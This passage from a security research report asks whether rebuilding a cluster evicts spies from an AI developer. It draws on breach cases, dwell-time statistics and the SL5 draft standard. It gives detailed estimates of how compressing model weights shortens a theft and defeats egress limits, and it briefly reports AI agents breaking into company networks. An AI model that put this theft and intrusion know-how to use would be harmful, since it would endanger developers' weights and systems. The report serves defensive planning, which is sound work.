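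In a clean rebuild, a service account that the developer forgets doesn't work on the new cluster, so its owner complains. If the developer instead copies the old account list across and then looks for entries to remove, a forgotten account keeps working and nobody notices.

### LastPass's rebuild and the stolen backup key

LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. On August 11, 2022, an automatic alert flagged an attempt to use a software developer's account for something it had no permission to do. An intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop, waited for him to sign in with multi-factor authentication, and then reached the environment where LastPass developed its software.

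In a notice that December, LastPass (2022) described removing this environment and "rebuilding a new environment from scratch". The company also replaced developers' machines and changed how they signed in. *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), issued by the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records that LastPass shut down, destroyed and rebuilt the affected environment over six weeks. The ICO took its facts largely from LastPass's letters and submissions, so this is weaker confirmation than a technical inspection would be.

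The rebuild couldn't recover what the intruder had already copied, which included 14 of about 200 source code repositories. Some of the code contained company passwords and keys in readable form, and LastPass prioritized replacing these. The code also contained an encrypted copy of the key that protected the backups of LastPass's customer database. LastPass believed this key was safe because the means of decrypting it existed only in the password vaults of four senior employees.

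One of those four, a senior engineer, was already under attack. On August 12, a day after the alert, an intruder got into the engineer's home computer through an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The intruder captured the master password by recording the engineer's keystrokes and used a stolen browser cookie to get past the second sign-in step. The password opened both the engineer's personal and work LastPass accounts because the engineer had linked them, as was common at the company.

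To copy the backups, the intruder needed the stolen key, a way to decrypt it, and an access key for the cloud storage. LastPass replaced its access keys between August 16 and 18, but this did little good because on August 20 the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault, which held such keys.

The intruder copied the backups between August 19 and September 22, according to cloud logs. If LastPass began its six-week rebuild soon after the alert, almost all of the copying happened during the rebuild. On September 15, LastPass told customers it had no evidence that the August incident involved their data. That statement concerned the development environment, which held no customer data, and the copying from the backups continued for another week.

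LastPass's separation from GoTo, the other half of its former parent company, then delayed the response. An alert about the second intrusion went to a mailing list of GoTo staff and one LastPass director on October 15. Neither side was sure who should handle it, and LastPass's security team didn't learn of the alert for 18 days.

Toubba (2023), LastPass's chief executive, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the company had declared the first incident closed and only later learned that someone had used the stolen information to pick targets and begin the second. The ICO is more cautious and leaves open whether the same people carried out both. The dates allow little time to choose a target after the alert, but the intruder may have been reading LastPass's files for some time before it. The company never found out how the laptop was compromised or everything the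 intruder did, partly because the intruder covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time.

Toubba mentions no intruder in the rebuilt environment, so the rebuild may have worked as LastPass intended. It ended one foothold, but another, on a home computer, gave access to something more valuable. Game theorists would count the stolen key as progress that survives a reset. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it found an intruder on a cluster and wiped the cluster, but didn't change the keys to its checkpoint backups.

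LastPass could still have protected its backups by re-encrypting them with a new key in mid-August, because the intruder had not copied them yet. A new key doesn't help a developer once a thief has an encrypted copy of the weights. The thief can keep that copy however many times the developer moves to a new cluster, and decrypt it whenever he obtains the old key, though the model may be out of date by then.

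The weakness that let the second intruder in also lasted much longer than the rebuild. In May 2023, LastPass prohibited employees from linking personal and work accounts. It didn't finish giving them all company-owned mobile devices until the end of 2024, under a policy that barred them from working on personal devices without approval.

### Marriott's purchase of a compromised network

When Marriott bought the hotel company Starwood in September 2016, an intruder had been in Starwood's network for more than two years. According to *Marriott penalty notice* (2020), the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of findings by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the intruder installed a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, in July 2014 and used it to install more malware. The intrusion exposed the personal data of about 339 million guests.

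According to the complaint against Marriott by the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, the intruders installed malware on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. They also collected the credentials of administrators and ordinary users and used them to move around the network. They went undetected for over four years. An intruder with access to an AI developer's network for that long, starting in March 2023, would have been there for the releases of both GPT-4 and GPT-5.5.

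The law firm Clifford Chance (2020) reports that Marriott did a limited examination of Starwood's systems when it bought the company and did not notice the intrusion. The ICO's £18.4 million fine does not cover that failure because it applies only to the period from May 25, 2018, when new European data protection rules took effect, according to *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*, Wired-Gov's repost of the regulator's announcement.

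The intrusion was discovered on September 7, 2018, when the intruders' activity in the reservation database triggered an alert. Accenture, which managed the database for Starwood, received the alert and told Marriott, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO slashes Marriott breach fine to £18.4m*. The FTC says the intruders still had access after the alert and exported more guest data on September 10.

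The acquisition changed the network's owner but left the machines, accounts and outside contractor largely as they were, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a new cluster. It is more useful for judging whether new management and a formal inspection are likely to expose an intruder, which they failed to do here. This is somewhat relevant to AI companies that merge, as xAI, SpaceX and Cursor did in 2026, if one relies on a quick inspection before connecting its engineers to another's systems.

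The case also offers some evidence that keeping networks separate works. Starwood's network stayed separate from Marriott's throughout the integration, and The Caterer quotes Marriott's assurance that the incident involved only Starwood's network, which Marriott no longer uses. The FTC mentions that Marriott integrated some Starwood systems during those two years, but neither regulator is reported to have found the intruders in Marriott's own network. The intruders had administrators' credentials and two years to try to enter it, but they may not have wanted to, since they could already reach the guest records.

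### A Microsoft key that outlived its retirement date

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The main source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, describes the group as affiliated with China.

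The intruders had a signing key, so they didn't need anybody's password. When a person signs in, the identity provider issues a token, a digital pass that other systems accept if it carries a valid signature. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens for any account the key covers, and those systems will accept them. Replacing a laptop, a password or a mail server doesn't prevent this while the key remains valid.

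Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It belonged to the identity system for consumer accounts, which Microsoft had designed more than 20 years earlier and whose keys it still replaced by hand. After this manual process contributed to a large outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys. It had automated key replacement in its newer system for businesses and intended to do the same for consumers, but hadn't by 2023. It also had no alert to tell staff when a key was too old.

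A stolen consumer key opened government mailboxes, which it should not have been able to do. Customers had asked Microsoft for one place where their software could find the valid keys for both its consumer and business systems. Microsoft provided it but did not adequately update the software that checks tokens, so some applications, including business email, accepted tokens signed with either system's keys. This exposed the newer business system to a theft from the older consumer one. An AI developer could create the same problem by connecting a carefully built cluster to an old sign-on system so that researchers can use both.

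The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15 and 16 through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft gave only to customers with a more expensive license. Microsoft disabled the key on June 24 and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying to trick users into giving up access to the same mailboxes. This is good evidence that the eviction worked and that a capable group starts trying to get back in the same day.

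Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the group had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In a September 2023 post, it said the key had probably leaked into a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024.

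If one hypothesis is correct, Storm-0558's access passed through a merger and lasted for years. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a maker of mobile network software, in April 2020, and believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a company login, which the engineer used on the same device. In this account, the intruders captured a sign-in token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer.

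Storm-0558 had access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about cloud administration and identity. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the signing key, because it is the only other known Storm-0558 intrusion into its network. However, the Cyber Safety Review Board found no direct evidence connecting the two. The claim that the intruders got into Microsoft's network through the acquired company is fairly well supported, but the claim that this access led them to the key remains a guess.

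Even the first half shows how onboarding an acquired company let intruders extend their foothold from a small company to a much larger one without breaking in again. Microsoft checked some acquired companies for signs of compromise, depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, but did not detect that this device was compromised before connecting it.

Storm-0558 has long been interested in account login systems. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attacks on Google and many other companies. The intruders wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and how companies stored the keys. An attacker with these interests would probably pay more attention to an AI developer's identity team than to its training cluster.

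Google's response to the 2009 attacks shows that a company can replace a system of this kind. Google reworked its identity system so that it records most credentials it issues and can reject a forged one even if the signature is valid. It also fully automated key replacement where possible. Google made these changes because it had been attacked, whereas Microsoft had still not made a similar change to its consumer system 14 years later.

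### Maersk's one surviving directory

The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild most of its computers in the summer of 2017 after the destructive malware NotPetya spread through its network. The malware had entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days.

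Maersk's directory of users, machines and permissions was much harder to recreate than the rest of its network. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each held a copy so that if one failed, the others could restore it, but the malware wiped all the connected servers at nearly the same time. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, the company eventually found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server before the malware reached it. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so staff carried it to England by air.

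Maersk had good reason to start again after the attack, but it went to great lengths to recover its old list of who was allowed to do what. It could install clean software on tens of thousands of machines within days. Without the list, though, it would have had to work out every employee's permissions again, and other systems could not have checked whom to admit. The attackers wanted to destroy data, and there is no sign that a spy was trying to keep access. But if somebody had added a hidden administrator account before the attack, the restored copy would have brought it back.

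Maersk was also trying to restart ports and ships, so its choice is a poor guide to what a company can do with time to prepare. An AI developer knows about a new cluster months in advance, and far fewer people need access to it than worked at Maersk. The developer could rebuild the list of users from scratch. The inconvenience would come afterwards, when researchers needed separate accounts for the new cluster and for everything else.

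### How the five cases compare

| Case | What the organization replaced | What it kept | Did access survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Nearly all the credentials exposed in the Okta breach | Four credentials it thought unused | Yes, until Cloudflare found the intruders; the São Paulo site refused them |
| LastPass, 2022 | The development environment, a laptop and readable secrets | The backup key; an engineer's home computer | No known access to the rebuilt environment, but an intruder copied the backups |
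| Marriott and Starwood, 2014–2018 | The owner and management | Starwood's network and accounts | Yes, for two years after the purchase |
| Microsoft, 2021–2023 | Keys in the newer business system | A consumer signing key from 2016 | The stolen key worked until Microsoft disabled it |
| Maersk, 2017 | Servers and personal computers | The directory of accounts, from one copy | No spy involved |

In the five cases, no intruder followed an organization that moved to new machines and new accounts at the same time. Where access lasted, the organization had kept what the access depended on. This is only weak evidence that a clean rebuild would work, because none of these companies tried one across its whole organization before learning of an attack.

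These mechanisms should also apply to AI developers, which buy much of the same software. OpenAI's research systems relied on Microsoft's Entra ID in 2024, and the forged tokens in the Storm-0558 case worked because parts of that identity service accepted the wrong key. There is no sign that Storm-0558 used the key against OpenAI. But an intruder who steals a signing key from an outside identity provider might be able to enter every cluster the developer connects to that provider, and the developer could not find the theft by searching its own systems.

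The comparison is much weaker for the route to the weights. The intruders at Microsoft, Starwood and LastPass wanted emails, guest records and backups, all of which were in systems those companies had used for a long time, so they did not need to move to new machines. An intruder who wants an AI developer's next model must reach the new cluster, because the weights will first exist there. Only the Cloudflare intruders are known to have tried something like this, and they failed, although they had just ten days.

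The LastPass intruder copied database backups over about five weeks without LastPass noticing at the time, which should worry any developer that keeps checkpoints in cloud storage. But emails and source code are small compared with terabytes of model weights, and none of these companies is known to have had a limit on outgoing data like the one Anthropic described in 2025. A thief with the same access as Storm-0558 could still have trouble getting the weights out.

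Cloudflare and LastPass rebuilt systems because each had found an intruder, so they searched hard for anything the intruder might have left behind. An AI developer usually moves to a new cluster because it wants more computing power. It has longer to plan, which makes a clean start easier, but it has less reason to suspect any particular account or machine. It is unlikely, for example, to return new hardware to the manufacturer because someone once tried to log in to it.

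AI developers are also younger than Microsoft or Starwood, so they should have fewer neglected systems like those that kept the 2016 key valid. This advantage may not last, because a fast-growing company can lose track of a service account within a year. It also would not have helped Cloudflare, whose four credentials belonged to modern cloud services in everyday use.

### Why published cases overstate survival

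These cases can show how access survives a change, but not how often it does. If a move removes an intruder the company never noticed, nobody investigates or writes a report. If the intruder keeps access, the company may eventually find him, and a regulator or customer may demand an explanation.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 intruders have access to companies that move to new systems, and 200 of them keep it. If 10 percent of those 200 cases become public, there are 20 reports of access that survived. If 1 percent of the other 800 become public, perhaps because someone examines the old machines later, there are eight reports of access that ended. A reader of the 28 reports would conclude that intruders survive a move 71 percent of the time, although the true figure is 20 percent.

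Starwood could easily have been one of the missing cases. If Marriott had shut down Starwood's network in early 2018, before the intruders triggered the alert, they would have lost every foothold on those machines. Marriott might never have learned that it had evicted anyone, even though the intruders would already have stolen the guest records.

The record also misses intruders who stay hidden after a move, and if they are common, the true survival rate could be higher than the reports suggest. On balance, though, the reports probably overstate survival, because intruders who survive a move can still expose themselves by mistake, as those at Cloudflare did when they changed an administrator group, while evicted intruders have no further chance to do so.

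Because of disclosure rules, the public cases also overrepresent thefts of personal data and correspondence, which companies tend to keep in long-lived systems that a rebuild does not replace.

AI developers could collect some of the missing evidence. When a developer retires a cluster, it could check a sample of the old disks and login records for intruders it had missed, then see whether those intruders' accounts or programs also appeared on the new cluster. Cloudflare did something similar when it had the manufacturers examine its São Paulo equipment and published the result, even though they found nothing. Such negative findings are rare, and a few dozen from AI developers would help more in estimating the survival chance, *q*, than famous breaches do.

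## How long access lasts: incident statistics and controlled tests

Companies that investigate break-ins publish statistics on dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry to detection. These statistics cover far more intrusions than the famous cases. Most of the victims probably stayed on the same systems, so the figures measure how long a foothold lasts when little disturbs it, not how a move to a new cluster would affect it.

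### Ordinary intruders and spies

The median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations. The median was 122 days both for spies and for North Koreans who had taken jobs as remote IT workers.

The overall median is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected, partly because it includes criminals who announce themselves, such as ransomware gangs, which have to contact their victims to get paid. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, and 14 percent of all its cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. But in 86 percent of all cases the victim found out some other way, so these announcements alone can't explain the short median.

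A median also does not depend on how long the longest cases last. Espionage groups were 16 percent of the attacker groups Mandiant observed in 2025. If 16 of every 100 intruders were spies and all 16 stayed longer than the 14-day median, the median would still be 14 days even if each spy stayed for ten years.

Some spies stay far longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and remained undetected for 393 days on average. Mandiant had been investigating these intrusions since March 2025, notably at law firms, technology companies and online software providers. It attributes them to a group with suspected links to China, which it calls UNC5221, and to closely related groups. The 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the median of 122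 days.

All of these figures leave out intruders nobody has found. Google expected companies to keep uncovering traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, and each late discovery would add a long stay to the statistics. The figures probably also leave out many short intrusions, because a company that catches an intruder on the first day may never call Mandiant.

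### How dwell times compare with the gaps between models

Assuming that the victim has the same chance of discovering an intruder every day, we can roughly estimate how many intruders would still be undetected when the next model arrives. If half of the spies are still hidden after 122 days, a quarter are still hidden after 244. The table applies this rule to two gaps between model releases: about 91 days between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and 14 months between OpenAI's new base models GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

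| Intruders | Still hidden after 91 days | Still hidden after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (median 14 days) | 1% | Almost none |
| Espionage (median 122 days) | 60% | 9% |
| BRICKSTORM (average 393 days) | 79% | 34% |

These percentages are not estimates of the survival chance, *q*, because an intruder can stay hidden and still lose access when the developer stops using the compromised machine. The rule is also crude, since victims probably catch careless intruders early and careful ones much later. If so, more than 9 percent of spies would last 14 months.

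Even so, the table suggests that ordinary detection won't reliably remove a capable spy between two releases a few months apart, though it removes many more spies over 14 months. If a developer trains a new base model only every 14 months, detection may remove more spies than the move to a new cluster and codebase does.

### What the BRICKSTORM intruders took

The intruders put the BRICKSTORM malware on appliances such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, which usually can't run security software and which security teams often don't monitor. They also regularly targeted the servers that manage a company's virtual machines. A developer that moved to a new cluster with new equipment would leave behind any copies on the old equipment. But the developer would probably keep its office appliances, and its engineers might connect to the new cluster through them.

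Much of what the intruders stole would also be useful after a move. In at least two cases, they copied servers that held the company's directory of accounts, its sign-on system or its password vault. In another, they apparently extracted every password in a vault. They read developers' and system administrators' email and used legitimate credentials to download internal code. Yoder and colleagues don't say that any victim was an AI developer, but AI developers have all these systems.

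Intruders had access to one victim's network from April 2024 until at least September 3, 2025, almost 17 months, according to *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the report with the National Security Agency and Canada's cybersecurity center. The earliest activity the agencies could date was on April 11, 2024, when the intruders used an internet-facing server. By the next day, the intruders had reached a directory server on the internal network. They also took cryptographic keys from the victim's sign-on server, and those keys might let them forge sign-ins, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key.

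Investigators often can't find out how such an intrusion began, because many organizations keep logs for only 90 days and the record of the intruder's entry is gone after 393 days. If a developer finds a spy on its old cluster after opening a new one and no longer has the old logs, it can't tell which accounts the spy had used before the move and would have to distrust all of them.

### Access after a clean-up

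In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders planted a new copy of the malware after the victim began investigating. A timer kept this copy silent until a date months away, so anyone monitoring the network would have seen no traffic from it before then. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that malware of this kind on network devices routinely survives standard clean-ups. A developer that copied an infected machine into its new environment could bring in a dormant foothold.

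Another victim thought it had fully removed a Chinese espionage group, but the group was back within days. The group had already been in the victim's Microsoft 365 systems for more than 18 months, according to Daily Security Review's *VerdantBamboo PLENET Backdoor Sustained 18-Month M365 Intrusion*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Volexity found the intrusion in September 2025 and says the group overlaps with UNC5221. The intruders had sometimes reached an infected file-storage machine through the victim's own remote-access service.

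A return within days can mean that the clean-up missed a foothold, which would count toward *q*, or that the intruder broke in again, which would count toward the re-entry chance, *r*. A new cluster helps more against a missed foothold, provided the foothold was on a machine the developer left behind. In either case, a training run that lasts for months leaves time for an intruder to return.

Keeping a network off the internet doesn't guarantee that an intruder's stay will be short either. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes a campaign, linked to a group called Velvet Ant, in which intruders kept access to some organizations for up to ten years. Some of the networks had no direct internet connection, and the intruders reached them through other systems that did. Anthropic plans to run some finished models in isolated environments, and this case suggests that the protection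 will depend on what those environments connect to. But critical infrastructure often runs on old equipment that operators are reluctant to change, so ten years is probably a poor guide to how long access would last in a cluster of new machines.

### Leaked secrets that still work

Passwords and keys can outlast the intruder's malware. GitGuardian, which alerted the xAI employee to the first leaked key, has retested a set of credentials that it found on public GitHub pages and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and more than 64 percent still worked a year later (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

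About nine in ten of the credentials that worked in January 2025 still worked 12 months later. The share of leaked credentials that still work is only somewhat higher for newer leaks: 66 percent for those from 2023, 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025. It seems that owners who replace a leaked credential mostly do so early, while the rest leave it for years. GitGuardian says they leave it because they are afraid of interrupting a running service.

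GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its percentages also cover only credentials that still worked when it first checked them, which excludes any already revoked. Many of the credentials it counted probably belong to hobby projects or open nothing valuable. A frontier developer should do better, as xAI did with its first leaked key. But a stranger may report a key leaked on a public page, while nobody will warn the developer about a key that a spy copied from a private server.

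Private code is also more likely to contain secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32 percent of internal repositories, compared with 6 percent of public ones. Among machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, it found that 44 percent held more than ten secrets and 59 percent were automated build and test machines, which many engineers share. A developer that connects its old build machines to a new cluster should assume they hold forgotten keys.

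### Two controlled tests

In a controlled test, unlike in most real intrusions, someone knows when access began and can check whether it has ended. Two such tests are relevant here, though neither involved an AI developer.

In 2019, the firmware security company Eclypsium tested what happens when a customer returns a rented server, and named the weakness it found Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a physical server from IBM's cloud and changed one bit in the firmware of the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the server remotely. They also added an administrator account on the controller. They then returned the server and rented the same machine again, identifying it by its serial numbers.

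IBM's clean-up had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. An attacker who put working malware in the firmware might have had access to the next customer who rented the server. IBM said it knew of no harm to customers and considered the risk low, while Eclypsium considered it critical. IBM then began rewriting the controller's firmware, erasing the logs and changing the passwords on every returned server before another customer received it.

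The test covered one provider and one maker's hardware, and the change itself did nothing, so it didn't show that an attacker could steal data this way. Protection has also improved. For example, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) mentions that some Nvidia chips can refuse firmware without a valid signature. Not every server uses such features, though. The test still matters for developers that move into a data center somebody else has used, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

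CISA ran its test, called SILENTSHIELD, at a US government civilian agency in 2023. CISA's staff posed as a foreign state's hackers and did not warn the agency's defenders. They got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had not fixed. This gave them control of one part of the network, but they couldn't get from there into the Windows part without credentials. They entered that part separately by phishing employees, and found an administrator's password stored without protection. The defenders noticed none of this for about five months.

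Five months is longer than the gap between some recent models. But the agency didn't rebuild its systems in that time, so the exercise didn't test whether CISA's team could keep its access through a move. A single agency that left a known flaw open may also be easier to hide in than a frontier developer that expects state attackers. More encouragingly, fully compromising one part of the agency's systems wasn't enough to get into the other, because credentials from the first part didn't work in the second.

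### How much access a theft requires

A thief who can copy the weights in a week doesn't need a foothold that lasts for months. The size of the file has been some protection, because a large transfer is slow or attracts attention. Brown and colleagues studied how much a thief could compress a model before sending it out, if further training could be used to repair it afterwards. They claim 16-fold to 100-fold compression with little loss of quality, enough to cut the time a theft takes from months to days.

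One set of estimates is for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, whose weights take up 3.6 terabytes. The estimates assume that the thief has already reached the weights and must keep daily traffic low enough to escape notice. For a service that provides text and images, stealing the full model would take about 118 days at the high end of the estimates, and stealing a version compressed 32-fold would take less than four. For a service that provides only text, compression cuts the time from 16 years to about six months. The time therefore depends as much on how much data the service normally sends out as on compression.

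Compression could greatly weaken a limit like the one Anthropic described. In the earlier example, a developer that stopped unexplained traffic above 20 gigabytes a day forced a thief to spend 100 days copying a 2-terabyte model. With 16-fold compression, he would need just over six days. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing him each day, his chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 37 to 94 percent. The developer could bring the copying time back to 100 days by lowering the limit to 1.25 gigabytes a day, if its legitimate work allows that.

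The experiments behind the claim used models much smaller than frontier models. The 16-fold figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent after compression. That model was compressed from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model to about 1.5 bits cut its score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The figures above 100 rest on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little under compression, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test whether it still worked.

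The paper argues that larger models may be easier to compress, which would make frontier models more exposed than the small ones in its experiments. This is plausible from its measurements but unproven at that scale. Developers often run models in a form that is already two to four times smaller, so a thief would gain less by compressing them further. The calculation also leaves out the computing a thief would have to do on the developer's machines, where somebody might notice it.

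If the result holds even partly, any single theft depends less on how long the attacker keeps access and more on when they have it, though lasting access would still help them choose the right week to steal.

Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A developer that found a stolen copy could use the mark to identify the site that leaked it.

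### AI and the cost of breaking in again

An intruder who loses access in a move has to find another way in, and AI may make that easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far models get through simulated attacks on a company network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulation in three of ten attempts, the first model to finish it. The institute estimated the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Developers have released more capable models since.

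Simulated networks are easier to attack than defended ones. The designers put a route to the goal into the network, whereas a real one may have no route that the model can find. Nobody was watching the simulation, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. On a real network, a noisy attempt can lead the defenders to close the weakness the attacker was using. The result therefore shows that a model can link many attack steps together, but gives much less evidence about whether it would go unnoticed.

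There is also some evidence from real networks. Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems, and OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mandiant did not think that AI had directly caused the breaches of 2025, and blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on ordinary failures by people and systems. These accounts can both be true because models improved a great deal between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

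An attacker can make more attempts when each one takes fewer resources. Suppose one attempt to break into a developer has a 5 percent chance of success, and a group has the staff for one attempt between two models. If AI lets the group make ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success rises to 40 percent. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because a developer that blocks one may learn to expect the next. As *r* rises, a surviving foothold adds less to the attacker's chances.

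New software on a new cluster doesn't rule out such attempts either. According to Kutscher, attackers first exploit a software flaw an average of seven days before a fix is released, so a developer who installs every update on the day it appears can still be exposed.

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in a new cluster before it opens, read logs that no human has time for, and find unneeded accounts among thousands of old ones. Mandiant's testers already use AI in mock attacks on clients. A frontier developer also has its newest model before anyone outside does, which gives it a head start in finding its own weaknesses. But it still has to fix them, and judging by GitGuardian's figures, many organizations are slow to fix what they find.

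## What standards and experts say a clean rebuild requires

Security standards for AI developers describe how to protect a site, and government guidance describes how to remove an intruder from a network. Neither counts a move to a new cluster as a protection in itself, but together they show fairly well what a developer would have to do for a move to evict an intruder.

Experts who ranked the field's priorities did not single out clean rebuilds either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, and none of the ten areas ranked most important was about removing intruders or starting clean. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI ranked first, and hardware that protects weights and code while they are in use ranked fourth. This is weak evidence of what the experts think of clean rebuilds,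 because the areas are broad. Incident-response playbooks, which could cover removing intruders, ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is writing a standard for RAND's highest security level. About 100 specialists contribute, including security engineers from frontier developers. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It leaves most other controls to existing government standards and later versions, so the omission of a subject doesn't mean the task force considers it unimportant.

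Under the draft, a developer trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. The machines that read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which are even more isolated. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and anything above the limit must travel on encrypted disks or similar media.

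These rules would be hard to follow under plans like Meta's, which spread training over several sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under the draft. They speculatively suggest that sites could instead exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

The draft doesn't set a figure for the data limit, but a rough calculation shows how tight it might have to be. If a developer wanted the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take two years, even after the thief compressed it 16-fold, the developer could let out only about 170 megabytes a day. At four bytes per token, that is about 43 million tokens of text, or 43,000 a day for each of 1,000 AI research agents. The draft suggests removing the models' reasoning from their answers before the answers leave the enclave, which would leave room for more answers. A popular chatbot would need far more output, and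 in her talk *Security* Thiergart lists whether developers could still run models for users at SL5 as an open question.

Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Engineers may not write and run code interactively there, but they can try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined machines with few privileges.

The AI chips must prove their identity and the state of their software, reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and prevent their host server from reading their memory. The developer tests a sample of chips before accepting them and inspects critical hardware, for example with X-rays. The signed-firmware rule applies to the AI chips, but the altered firmware in the Cloudborne test was in the server's management controller, whose protection would depend on the other frameworks that the developer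 follows.

Current chips do not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on the server's main processor, and makers of commercial chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them in a future cluster has to request them long before ordering the chips.

Outside data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for attacks and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening reliably stops a sophisticated attacker. The developer also keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them continuously and makes subcontractors follow the same rules.

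The draft sets five levels of sensitivity for staff. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. At least one must also help approve any operation on the weights. The developer rescreens people at this level every 13 months and monitors their activity in between. At the recent pace of Grok releases, about four models would come out between screenings. These rules matter because a move affects a recruited employee less than any other foothold. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

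### Access inherited from older systems

The draft has no rule about access that a new network inherits from an old one. Its section on identity covers only how to verify the identity of AI chips. It has no instruction for the developer to issue employees new accounts, retire old service accounts or replace stored keys when the new network opens. The existing standards it builds on may cover some of this.

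An air gap would remove much of the inherited access. The new network couldn't reach an outside sign-on system, so the developer would need a separate one inside. An intruder could use a stolen password only from a terminal in a guarded room, which would stop nearly all intruders working from abroad.

Old accounts and old code could still carry over. If the developer saves time by copying its old account directory into the new sign-on system, as Maersk did after NotPetya, any account an intruder added will be copied too. He would still need someone inside to use that account. Old code is the more serious problem because it can run without him. A signature shows that the developer approved a program, not that it is harmless, and a reviewer may miss a few malicious lines in a very large codebase. Inside an enclave, those lines would have difficulty sending the weights out, but they might still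 sabotage the training.

### Know-how that no cluster can contain

A developer can gather its model weights on a few guarded servers, but not its training methods and design knowledge. Even a visitor who glances at a screen may learn something useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge can leak.

Their main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing information so that few people know the whole method. The lower levels of protection mostly consist of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, divided networks and a program against insider threats. The highest two could involve shielded, isolated offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer first needs suitable protection for its weights and then adds these measures, but the target levels can differ, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

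A clean rebuild could also help a little to protect know-how, even though the same researchers bring it with them. A developer usually has to decide who will work on a new model, and could share the full design with fewer people at that point. Protecting the weights also protects some of the know-how, since a thief can work out some of the methods from them.

### Six conditions for a clean rebuild

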